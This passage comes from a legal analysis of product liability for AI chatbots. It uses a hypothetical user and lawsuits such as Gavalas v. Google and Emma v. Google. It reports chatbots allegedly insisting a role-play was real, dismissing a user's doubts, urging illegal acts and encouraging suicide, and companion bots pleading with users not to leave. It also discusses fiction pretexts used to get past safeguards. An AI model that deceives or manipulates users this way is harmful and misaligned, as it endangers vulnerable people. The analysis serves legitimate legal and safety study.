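The rule has exceptions. Hospitals and prisons can be liable because they have custody of the person. A careless defendant can be liable if they caused a mental illness so severe that the person did not understand the act or could not resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added that a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable even if the person who died could still control their actions. Some courts have moved further from the old rule and ask mainly whether the suicide was foreseeable.

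The exception for mental illness fits users who became delusional better than users who were in despair but understood their situation. Families of users in despair will probably have to rely on foreseeability and on the general duty that Judge Conway recognised in *Garcia*. Owen does not need an exception because he fell by accident.

### One user or some users

Whether a court finds the harm foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically it describes that harm. Nobody at the company could have predicted that an accountant called Owen would climb a particular roof in the fifth week of a story, but it was easy to predict that, among many millions of users, a few would lose track of a fiction and do something dangerous.

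The law professor Anat Lior argues for the general description. In Yao's summary, she holds that AI systems' failure to behave as their makers want is foreseeable as a class, even if no one can foresee the particular failure. One good reason to accept this is that a model writes new text each time. If a company had to pay only for sentences it could have predicted, it would be safer from lawsuits the less it understood its own model. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the behaviour of such systems as partly random and shaped by the user during the exchange, which makes requiring exact prediction seem even less realistic.

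One objection is that any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. A product with hundreds of millions of users will be in use around the time of almost every kind of accident, and "somebody will get hurt" describes all of them. Yao objects more narrowly that general foreseeability may establish that a developer owes some duty of care but does not help a court divide the fault.

In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the California Supreme Court explained that judges deciding whether a duty exists should ask whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause this kind of harm. The jury later considers the particular defendant's conduct and the particular injury when it decides breach and causation.

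A judge still has to choose how broad the category should be. Garcia's lawyers took a middle position when they wrote of "foreseeable harms to young people like Sewell" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). A sensible limit would require a description specific enough to point to a precaution. "Some users will get hurt" is too vague because it gives an engineer nothing to fix. "Some users deep in a story will ask whether it is real, and act on a false answer" would meet the requirement, since the model could step out of the story and tell the truth. Anthropic's rule that its models must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks suggests that it, at least, has already foreseen something close to this.

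*Weirum*, the radio contest case, used a description at about this level. The California Supreme Court held that "reckless conduct by youthful contestants, stimulated by defendant's broadcast, constituted the hazard", without asking whether the station could have foreseen those two teenagers or that stretch of road. The drivers' recklessness therefore did not relieve the station of liability. The court also addressed the worry that every business offering something scarce would be liable for the resulting rush. It distinguished the contest because only the first listener to arrive could win, and live updates kept intensifying the chase.

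Later courts have read *Weirum* narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne sued the singer and the record company. A California appeals court held that the death was not foreseeable, noting that there had been no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". The lack of interaction protected the record company, but the same reasoning would help Owen, whose handler wrote back to him for five weeks and answered his question about the mission.

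### *Gavalas v. Google*

The lawsuit most like Owen's case is one that Joel Gavalas filed in federal court in San Jose, California, on 4 March 2026, after the death of his son Jonathan. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) gives the fullest account of the allegations.

In August 2025, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man going through a difficult divorce, began using Google's chatbot, Gemini, for shopping, writing and travel plans. He often spoke to it through Gemini Live, a voice feature designed to detect emotion and respond in kind. He named it Xia, and it called him "My King". The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that the complaint alleges Gemini convinced him it was a sentient superintelligence and that he had been chosen to free it from captivity.

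According to Gizmodo, he also asked Gemini that August whether they were in a "role playing experience so realistic" that a player might wonder if it was a game. Gemini allegedly said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response".

Over the following weeks, his father alleges, Gemini told Jonathan that his father was a foreign asset and that federal agents were watching the house. When Jonathan sent a photograph of a car's number plate, Gemini claimed to have traced the car to the agents. It pushed him to buy guns illegally and to break into warehouses, once to steal a medical mannequin it described as its body. On 29 September he drove to a logistics hub near Miami airport with knives and tactical gear, under instructions to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses, but no truck came. Gemini then encouraged suicide as a way for them to be together, and Jonathan died on 2 October.

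Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role play. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* adds that Gemini had "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, but concedes that AI models "are not perfect". Jay Edelson, who represents the plaintiffs in both the Gavalas and Raine cases, told O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, that "not perfect" was the kind of thing to say about a bad recipe for kung pao chicken.

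If Gemini was role-playing, the conversations are difficult to call a misuse, because general-purpose chatbots role-play every day. For the role-play explanation to help Google, it needs to show that Jonathan knew he was playing, and his question suggests that he was unsure. The reminders that Gemini was an AI do not show that he knew, because he already believed it was a conscious AI and needed to be told that the missions were invented.

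The complaint goes further, alleging that "Google designed Gemini to never break character", according to Fortune (2026). Evidence for that would show that staying in character was an intended feature of the product.

Google has better arguments about causation. Police had arrested Jonathan that January on a domestic violence charge, to which he pleaded not guilty. In September he accepted an agreement that barred him from having weapons, and later that month a traffic stop put him in breach of it. Google could argue that these pressures would have overwhelmed him even without Gemini. He also told Gemini several times that he was afraid of dying. Google could cite this as evidence that he understood what death meant, which would make it harder to apply the exception to the suicide rule for people who do not understand their act. His father could answer that Jonathan was afraid because he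 still partly doubted a story that Gemini kept telling him was true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 15 May. It argued that a chatbot's changing output is not a suitable target for product liability, and that the father had no basis for claims under California's unfair competition law (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). MLex reports that the plaintiffs replied in June that deliberate design choices do not turn a computer's output into protected expression. Google responded in July that nobody can base an injury claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, or on "editorial judgments" about when Gemini should refuse (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). As far as published reports show, the motion is undecided.

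None of these reported arguments depends on Jonathan having misused Gemini, so a misuse defence would matter only if the case continues. The point about editorial judgments could then make that defence harder, because a company that decides when its model should refuse can't easily claim that it never considered where a conversation might lead.

### What a company could have known

Developers' own usage figures are the most direct evidence that some users are at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

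In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of roughly 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to lead the user to act against their own values. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, which count people rather than conversations. Both companies also relied on automated classifiers, which can be badly wrong about rare events.

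These figures do not show that chatbots caused the distress, and many of the people were presumably unwell before they opened the app. This hardly matters for foreseeability, because a company that knows such people are among its users has to plan for them. The figures also do not isolate roleplay. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, put games and roleplay at 0.4% of messages, which would still be about ten million of the around 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

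The restatement judges a design by what was foreseeable when the product was sold, so the date of OpenAI's estimate is a problem for some plaintiffs. OpenAI published it six months after Adam Raine's death, and a few weeks after Jonathan Gavalas died while using another company's chatbot. But OpenAI must have had the underlying data before it published the estimate, and a court can order it to disclose when it first looked. Developers also replace their models every few months, so what a company learns from one model should count against it when it releases the next.

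Not testing for a misuse is a poor excuse for failing to foresee it. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a case in which a court found the misuse of an Ingersoll-Rand machine foreseeable and the company's precautions inadequate. A manager had testified that the company tested no additional safety features because doing so would be a "complete waste of time". Joseph Miller of the campaign group PauseAI UK told Chow that Google's safety framework for Gemini 2.5 included no tests for manipulation or psychosis, and that spontaneous persuasion into delusion is extremely difficult to test for. Miller is a critic of the industry, and Google's own documents would be better evidence. The tests by Moore and colleagues show that researchers have since partly overcome the difficulty he described.

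Automatic flags are stronger evidence because they concern the user who was hurt. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that his son's messages set off 38 "sensitive query" flags and that Google did not restrict his account in response. The Raines make a similar allegation against OpenAI. A company that has such flags can no longer say it knew only about users in general. Still, a flag may be a false alarm, and Google could not have predicted from a label as broad as "sensitive" that Jonathan would drive to an airport. O'Brien reports that Edelson did not know whether human reviewers had seen the most alarming conversations. Staff could not read the messages of a million people every week, but software that can recognise distress could also make the model stop playing its character.

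Unproven allegations in earlier lawsuits can also put a company on notice, because the company learns from them what to investigate. Google had been a defendant in *Garcia* since October 2024, and Judge Conway refused to dismiss most of that case about three months before Jonathan first used Gemini. By March 2026, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) described a growing number of lawsuits over AI safety.

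*Emma v. Google*, filed on 4 November 2026, concerns a later period. Emma, aged 13, began using a search feature built on Gemini heavily on her school laptop in December 2025. By March, she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her lawyers allege that it helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. According to the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), they also allege that Google's executives knew the model they released in December 2025 was the most dangerous yet. Internal documents showing this would help her case far more than other people's complaints.

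### Getting round a safeguard

A company might accept that its safeguards could fail and still object to paying a user who defeated them on purpose. The closest legal parallel is the defence for altered products. Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) explain in *Product Liability and Safety* that an injured person recovers nothing if the product materially changed after leaving the defendant's control and the change caused the injury. New York applies this defence especially broadly. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes a federal appeals ruling that the maker of a meat grinder was not liable after the plaintiff's fellow employees removed its safety guard, "however foreseeable" the destruction of that key safety feature may have been.

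A user who falsely claims to be writing a novel does not alter the product, and the next user gets the same model with the same safeguards. OpenAI could compare the false claim to cutting the safety guard off a machine, but the comparison is weak because the safeguards remain in place. It fits better when someone downloads an openly available model and retrains it to stop refusing, which does alter the product.

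New York's defence also depends on the guard having been well designed. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a post-hole digger badly injured Jessica Bowers after its owner had removed a plastic safety shield that years of use had damaged beyond repair. The state's highest court, in an opinion by Judge Abdus-Salaam, let her claim stand because there was evidence that the shield itself was badly designed. OpenAI has admitted a similar weakness, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which are an ordinary use of the product. California's starting rule is more favourable to injured people. The federal court in *Sentry Insurance v. American National Fire Insurance* read the state's law as holding makers liable even for modified products if they should have foreseen the unintended use.

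One possible test of whether misuse is foreseeable is how much effort it takes the user to get past a model's safeguards. If adding one sentence overcomes a refusal, the company should expect ordinary people to do it, including children and people in crisis, whereas hardly anyone will manage a bypass that takes a specialist all day. Testers can also measure this effort. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the other's.

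The effort a bypass took is a poor test by itself, though. A desperate person may keep trying for hours, and that persistence may be a symptom of the crisis rather than a free choice. Once somebody publishes a method that took an expert a day to find, anyone can copy it in a minute. Sometimes a bypass is easy only because an honest novelist would make the same request in the same words. Courts would do better to treat effort as evidence of how foreseeable the bypass was, and then ask whether the company could have closed the gap at a reasonable cost without refusing ordinary fiction.

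### Open, believed and pretext fiction

In open fiction, roleplay is the product's intended use, and the user knows the story is invented. If a user copies a stunt from the plot and gets hurt, a court will probably reason as judges did in the game cases and treat the decision as the user's own. A few users will always imitate stories, but it is hard to think of a precaution against this that wouldn't spoil adventure stories.

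A misuse defence should usually fail, however, when the user believes the fiction. By late 2025 the major developers had evidence of this danger from usage data, lawsuits and published research. Owen's company would find it very hard to convince a California jury that acting on a false answer to a direct question was "highly extraordinary". It would have a better defence against a user who believed just as firmly but never asked, never mentioned losing sleep and set off no flags, because the model would have had no reason to break character.

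AI developers know that people disguise requests as stories, but a company can foresee this and still not be liable for the harm that follows. If an adult plausibly describes a novel, shows no sign of distress and then uses the answer to do something reckless, perhaps no reasonable safeguard could have told that adult from a writer. The same request is much less convincing from someone whose messages the software has been flagging for weeks, and the company already has the information it needs to recognize the pretext.

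## Whether a warning is enough

If a developer should expect some users to lose track of a story, the easiest precaution is to warn them. Most chatbots already display some kind of notice. In court, a notice can help either side. Owen can argue that the company did not warn him properly, and the company can answer that it did and he carried on.

### What a claimant has to prove

Courts word failure-to-warn claims differently, but the injured person usually has to prove four things. Suppose fumes from a tin of floor varnish reach a boiler's pilot light in the next room and catch fire.

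- The maker knew, or should have known, that the fumes could travel that far.
- The danger was not obvious to ordinary buyers. A kitchen knife needs no label about cutting.
- The notice was inadequate. It might have been too vague ("use with care"), or in the wrong place, or visible only after the buyer had opened the tin.
- A proper notice would have prevented the fire, because the buyer would have turned off the boiler.

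Judge Conway let a claim of this kind proceed in *Garcia*. Owen could probably prove the first point from the industry's usage data. On the second, the company would say that a man who proposes a spy story needs no label telling him it is a story. That is true on the first evening, but it is less obvious that weeks of play can make a fiction feel real, or that the model will stay in character when a user sincerely asks for the truth. Many people would assume that a chatbot would break character then. The line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes covers neither danger, since most readers would take it to mean wrong dates and bad arithmetic.

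The fourth point is much harder, because Owen has to show what he would have done after reading a sentence that nobody showed him.

### The heeding presumption

Many states help claimants by applying a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes that the injured person would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the maker produces evidence that they would not have. The presumption comes from a comment in the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement, which let a seller who gave a warning assume that buyers would heed it. Courts then applied the same assumption in favor of injured people when the seller had given no adequate warning. Texas did so in *Technical Chemical v. Jacobs* (1972) and New Jersey in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), and Missouri and Massachusetts also accept the presumption. Pennsylvania has largely limited it to people who had no choice about their exposure,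 such as workers around asbestos. Connecticut's product liability statute requires claimants to prove that they would have heeded an adequate warning.

California has not adopted the presumption that a warning would have made a difference, which matters because many of the chatbot suits are there. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned doctors that its antidepressant Zoloft could lead to suicide. Her husband's doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did give. A federal judge applying California law declined to apply the presumption, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit agreed that she had not shown that the warning would have changed her husband's treatment.

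Even where the presumption applies, it fits a deluded user badly, because it depends on the reader taking a warning at face value. By the fifth week, Owen might have read "this story is fiction" as what a spy agency would put on the screen. A chatbot can also explain away a user's doubt, as Gemini allegedly did when it told Jonathan Gavalas that his question was a dissociation response.

The more convincingly Owen shows that he had lost touch with reality, the harder it is to believe that a notice would have stopped him. If he says he was lucid enough to heed one, the company will ask why he climbed onto the roof. The company would also point out that he ignored the notices he did have, and Texas courts do not presume that someone who ignored an adequate instruction would have followed a better one.

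His best option is to be specific about the date. In the third week he still had doubts and asked about them. He wanted to know the truth, so it is reasonable to believe that a true answer then might have worked.

### From the terms of use to a parent's phone

A warning in the terms of use is badly timed, because people see it before they have started a roleplay and while they are trying to get past the page. It may still help the company argue that the user accepted the risk, but hardly anyone will remember it weeks later.

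A permanent warning on the screen is harder to miss at first, but easier to ignore after repeated use. Character.AI has displayed one telling users that what its characters say is made up. This is better than Owen's line about mistakes because it identifies the right danger. But the warning is the same whether a user is enjoying a detective story or packing a bag for a mission they believe is real.

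A reminder during a long session has better timing, but the character's next message can contradict it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted for 15 minutes with a bot imitating popular companion apps, then tried to leave. Some got a reply such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" If a banner suggests a break and the character answers like that, the company has given the user two conflicting messages, and the user is probably more attached to the character.

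Breaking character avoids this conflict because the model stops playing its role and answers plainly. In Owen's case, it would have written that there was no mission or handler and that the car outside had nothing to do with the story. It could also respond to what he had just typed, which a banner does not do. The drawback is that the model will interrupt some novelists and players by mistake. A lawyer could call the break a warning or a design feature, and Owen would probably plead both.

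A crisis referral differs from a warning because it tells someone in danger where to find help. Google has updated Gemini to direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Owen never mentioned suicide, so he would not have seen one. A referral also does not make the rest of what the model writes safe. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, reports that most chatbots offered crisis resources when testers imitated the way teenagers talk about suicide. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested a chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old, the chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time.

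An alert to a parent is the only one of these notices that reaches a person whose judgement the conversation has not affected. It suits children, whose parents have authority over them, much better than adults like Owen, who might reasonably object to an app that writes to his wife. It can also do damage if the parent is the reason for the distress, or if teenagers stop confiding in anything that reports on them. (Warning a possible victim or the police raises separate questions, because the danger is then to somebody else.)

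### When the character denies the notice

Critics of disclaimers argue that a notice is worthless if the character then insists that it is human or that the story is true. A useful California precedent is *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), in which an antibiotic's label warned of a fatal blood disorder, but the company had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors prescribed it for minor infections. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the promotion had cancelled out the warning. Owen could argue that his handler also cancelled out the notice beneath the window, and much more directly, because the company's own model contradicted it in answer to his question.

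The objection is weaker when the user knows the exchange is fiction. A player who asks a suspect in a murder mystery whether he is a robot does not want a disclosure, and the suspect's "no" deceives no one. The notice no longer justifies the denial when the user asks sincerely, or when the character denies being an AI, unprompted, to someone who seems confused.

The content of the notice matters too. Reminders that Gemini was an AI contradicted nothing in Jonathan Gavalas's alleged delusion.

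### Experiments on labels and reminders

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that telling people a chatbot is not human has very little effect. In the first, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no notice, a second saw a card and a permanent banner labelling the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the same label and the bot's instructions.

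| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But they learned nothing new from it, because 98–99% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Among people who had seen no label, 29.5% thought they had seen one. The instructions did contain new information, and that halved the effect.

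Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied behaviour closer to the flattery in the lawsuits. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A banner stayed above the chat for all eight turns. Some participants saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Others saw a stronger warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one version added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

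The stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. The largest of these changes was 0.18 of a standard deviation. But participants felt just as understood by the chatbot, were no more willing to make up the quarrel, and remained about as sure that they had been right. The results don't rule out a small drop in that certainty, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, people seem to have accepted the chatbot's view of the quarrel even when they doubted the chatbot more.

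Neither experiment measured attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for 21 days but did not test reminders. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Those who most wanted company saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Reminders might reduce these effects by making the chatbot seem less human, but the trial did not try to change that impression, so the link may simply reflect who those users were.

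*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) also cites accounts from users who felt attached to a chatbot even though they knew its apparent consciousness was simulated. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, go further and argue that reminders may do harm. Their opinion paper of February 2026 is described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or gossip, so a reminder could encourage more confiding and deepen the bond. It could also make a lonely person feel lonelier. Their gravest concern is that a user who is told that a companion does not exist in this world may want to leave the world too, and they cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide and had written of joining the chatbot.

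That message is evidence that the wish exists, but not that a reminder caused it, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. The milder claim about loneliness has some support in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of online posts by Character.AI users. About a fifth of the posts described emotional attachment, and some users found the chatbot's artificial nature itself painful. People who post about an app are not typical of its users, so the proportion may be far lower among the rest.

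The two labelling experiments used short conversations with adults about politics or quarrels. Neither included teenagers, people several weeks into a roleplay, or people who already believed the story, and neither tested a model that steps out of character. MSUToday (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them. A trial could also vary the timing, for example by comparing a reminder every three hours with one that appears only when a user asks whether the story is real.

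A company can hardly rely on a banner in court if banners of that kind change nothing. But these findings also weaken a family's claim that the company should have displayed one, because they suggest that the banner would not have prevented the death. A better failure-to-warn claim would be that the company should have disclosed what the system was instructed to do, since that kind of notice worked on the British participants. For Owen, the notice might have read, "This character will tell you the mission is real even if you ask."

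### Dangers a company could design out

If that sentence were printed on a real product, the obvious question would be why the company did not simply stop the character from doing it. The same question arises in American product law. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger must do so rather than leave a significant part of it in place and rely on a warning.

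The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, and it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against doing this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. Martinez still won, because competitors were already using a safer design for the tyre's edge. The court reasoned that people get distracted, forget and misjudge, and that a safer tyre protects them when they do. A user five weeks into a story is at least as likely to overlook a warning label as a mechanic at work.

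The rule applies only when a safer design is reasonable, and some of the risks of roleplay are hard to separate from its appeal. Many players want a sad story to still affect them the next morning, and preventing that would mean making every character flat. For an adult who knows that the story is invented, an honest notice about how absorbing long sessions can become is probably the right precaution, and a court should be slow to demand more. This argument holds despite the experiments, because a warning can respect a person's choice without changing it. Most people who read a climbing gym's warning, for example, still climb.

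The argument depends on the adult knowing which parts are fiction, and by the third week Owen's messages suggested that he no longer did.

### California's companion chatbot law

California has written some of these notices into law. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a company cannot avoid the law by marketing a chatbot as a homework helper. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably covers some general-purpose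 chatbots.

The law puts several duties on the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users in California. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must tell users they are not. It must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. It must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The operator must tell any user it knows to be a minor that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, remind them of this and suggest a break.

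The law would do little for Owen. He knew his handler was an AI and he did not mention suicide, so he had no right to any notice during the chat. The law also does not require a model to disclose that a story is fictional.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If each missed reminder counts as one, a teenager who should have received 100 reminders but got none could claim $100,000. The claimant must still show that the violation caused the injury. That may be difficult for missed reminders, given the experiments, and easier for a missing crisis protocol.

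Compliance is not a defence to other claims. The law expressly does not relieve an operator of duties under any other law, so a company that sent every notice on time could still be liable for a defective design. It could offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which is how courts usually treat compliance with safety rules, but the jury could decide that a careful company would have done more.

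The legislature soon moved beyond notices. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which is named after Adam Raine and which OpenAI supported. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps a periodic AI notice for children but adds many design requirements. By default, a child's session will end after an hour and the chatbot will not carry memories between conversations. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or conscious, which answers the objection about characters that deny the notice, though only for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the statute also lets them respond to a credible and imminent threat by giving the child a direct connection to a crisis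 line instead of notifying a linked parent.

### *Emma v. Google*

*Emma v. Google* will test whether the 2025 law reaches a general-purpose product. The EdTech Law Center, which represents the 13-year-old's family, dates the suit to 4 November 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) says it was filed in a California state court on 2 November. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has since moved to federal court. The claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and violation of the companion chatbot law. No court has ruled on any of them.

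Emma did not set up a roleplay or go looking for a companion. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot appeared one day in her search results on a school laptop and later convinced her she had several serious psychological disorders. At one point she asked it how to stop her "addiction" to talking with AI. Google could argue that a search tool is for research, not relationships. The family can answer that the legal test is what the system is capable of, and that thousands of messages a month look more like a relationship than a search. The school account also gives them a strong argument that Google knew she was a minor.

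Their failure-to-warn claim avoids some of Owen's difficulties because it can rest on what Google should have told the adults. Emma's parents say they did not know she had access to the chatbot, and it is easy to believe that they would have acted on a clear warning, even without a heeding presumption. To show that Google knew of the danger, the lawyers cite tests by KORA, a nonprofit research initiative. In those tests, the model released that December failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed only three. The date of the tests will matter, because results that came out after the release would not show what Google knew before it.

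The complaint says that Google's products never issued "an alert of any kind". That may support the negligence claim, but the 2025 law required crisis referrals and reminders to the child, not alerts to parents or schools. Emma's lawyers say that an alert from the school's separate monitoring software eventually saved her. It went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier and was still on the list only because someone had set the software up wrongly. Emma's mother then logged into the account and watched her writing a suicide note, and Emma's father stepped in.

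The family lives in North Carolina, which further complicates the case. The 2025 law defines an operator as someone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California. Google does that, but Emma was not one of those users, so the court will have to decide whether she can rely on the law. If the court applies North Carolina law to the other claims, the family could not claim strict liability, which that state does not allow in product cases, and Google could plead contributory negligence against a 13-year-old.

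Adam's Law repeals the 2025 rules on reminders for minors from 1 January 2027, but its own notices do not become compulsory until 1 July, so California will require neither for six months. Google may argue that the repeal also ends any part of Emma's claim that rests on the old reminders, because California courts have sometimes applied a repeal to pending suits when the legislature did not preserve them. The crisis protocol remains in force, and Emma's allegation that the chatbot helped her plan her own funeral fits that part of the law better than the reminder rules.

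## When the user harms someone else

A notice on a chatbot's screen does not protect people who never see it. Suppose Owen reaches the warehouse roof safely, mistakes the night watchman for an enemy agent and pushes him down the stairs. The watchman had no part in the spy story and never accepted the terms of use, so the terms do not limit his claim. He was not careless either, so a jury could not reduce his award for his own fault.

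The victim's loss is still the hardest kind to divide, because Owen pushed him on purpose. A poorly designed safeguard can look like a small failing next to a deliberate attack, and the company can fairly say that it never touched anybody. But Owen might not have been on the roof if the model had told him the truth in the third week. Either an innocent man goes without full compensation or a careless company pays for someone else's attack.

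### The rule against having to control other people

American law does not generally require anyone to stop another person from doing harm. A customer in a bar who overhears a stranger threatening to hurt someone has no legal duty to intervene or warn the victim. Courts make two main exceptions.

One basis for a duty to prevent harm by someone else is a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. Parents must take reasonable care to control young children, and prisons must do the same with inmates. A hotel owes its guests some protection from intruders.

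The other exception covers defendants whose own conduct made the misconduct more likely. Someone who lends a car to a friend who is plainly drunk can be liable to a pedestrian the friend runs over. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment. *Weirum*, the radio contest case, rests on a similar idea, and the driver who died in that case was not taking part in the contest.

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, the California Supreme Court held that a defendant who did not help create a danger generally has to protect the victim only if a special relationship exists. Much therefore depends on how lawyers describe the company's conduct. If the watchman complains that nobody at the company called the police, he is alleging a failure to control Owen and needs a special relationship. If he complains that the model told Owen the mission was real,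 he is alleging that the product helped create the danger, and ordinary negligence may be enough. This second argument is stronger against a chatbot that reinforced a delusion than against one that answered factual questions from someone who already meant to kill.

### Dividing fault with someone who acted on purpose

States disagree about whether a jury hearing the watchman's claim should weigh the company's carelessness against Owen's deliberate act. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), someone attacked a customer in the parking lot of a California bar. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the customer. An appeals court held that the bar owed only its 20% of the non-economic damages.

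Florida's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a man in a Walmart parking lot. It refused to let the careless defendants reduce their liability by blaming the gunman, because better security was supposed to prevent that kind of crime. In 2023 the legislature changed this rule for property owners and operators, but not for other defendants, so the older rule probably still applies to an AI developer.

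Suppose the watchman has $1 million in economic losses and $3 million in other losses, and the jury would put 75% of the fault on Owen and 25% on the developer. If Owen has no money, the results are as follows.

| Rule | What the developer pays | What the watchman never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own percentage | 25% of $4m = $1m | $3m |
| California | $1m + 25% of $3m = $1.75m | $2.25m |
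| Florida, if the jury cannot count Owen's share | $4m | Nothing |

If the chatbot was defective, the European Union's directive would lead to the same result as Florida's rule, because under the directive a third party's act does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

Under California's approach, oddly, a careless company is likely to pay less the more vicious the attack is. Florida's approach can make a company pay all the damages even when it was only slightly at fault. The American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment offers a reasonable compromise, under which a careless defendant covers the attacker's share only if it failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of that kind of attack. A developer whose staff had already identified a user as dangerous would fit that description much better than one whose model answered a few questions.

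The attacker often can't pay a court award (lawyers call this being "judgment-proof"). Of the four users in the lawsuits below, two are dead, one was in custody for his alleged crimes, and a court committed the fourth to a mental health facility. Liability insurance rarely helps, because it usually excludes deliberate harm, and California law forbids insurers to cover wilful acts. Victims therefore sue the developer, and the underlying dispute is over who pays the user's share of the damages.

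Owen's delusion would not excuse him, since American courts generally hold people with a mental illness liable for the harm they do. It could still affect the percentages of fault, because Owen formed his intention partly because of what the chatbot told him, unlike a man who already intended to kill before he used it.

### Two lawsuits from one set of conversations

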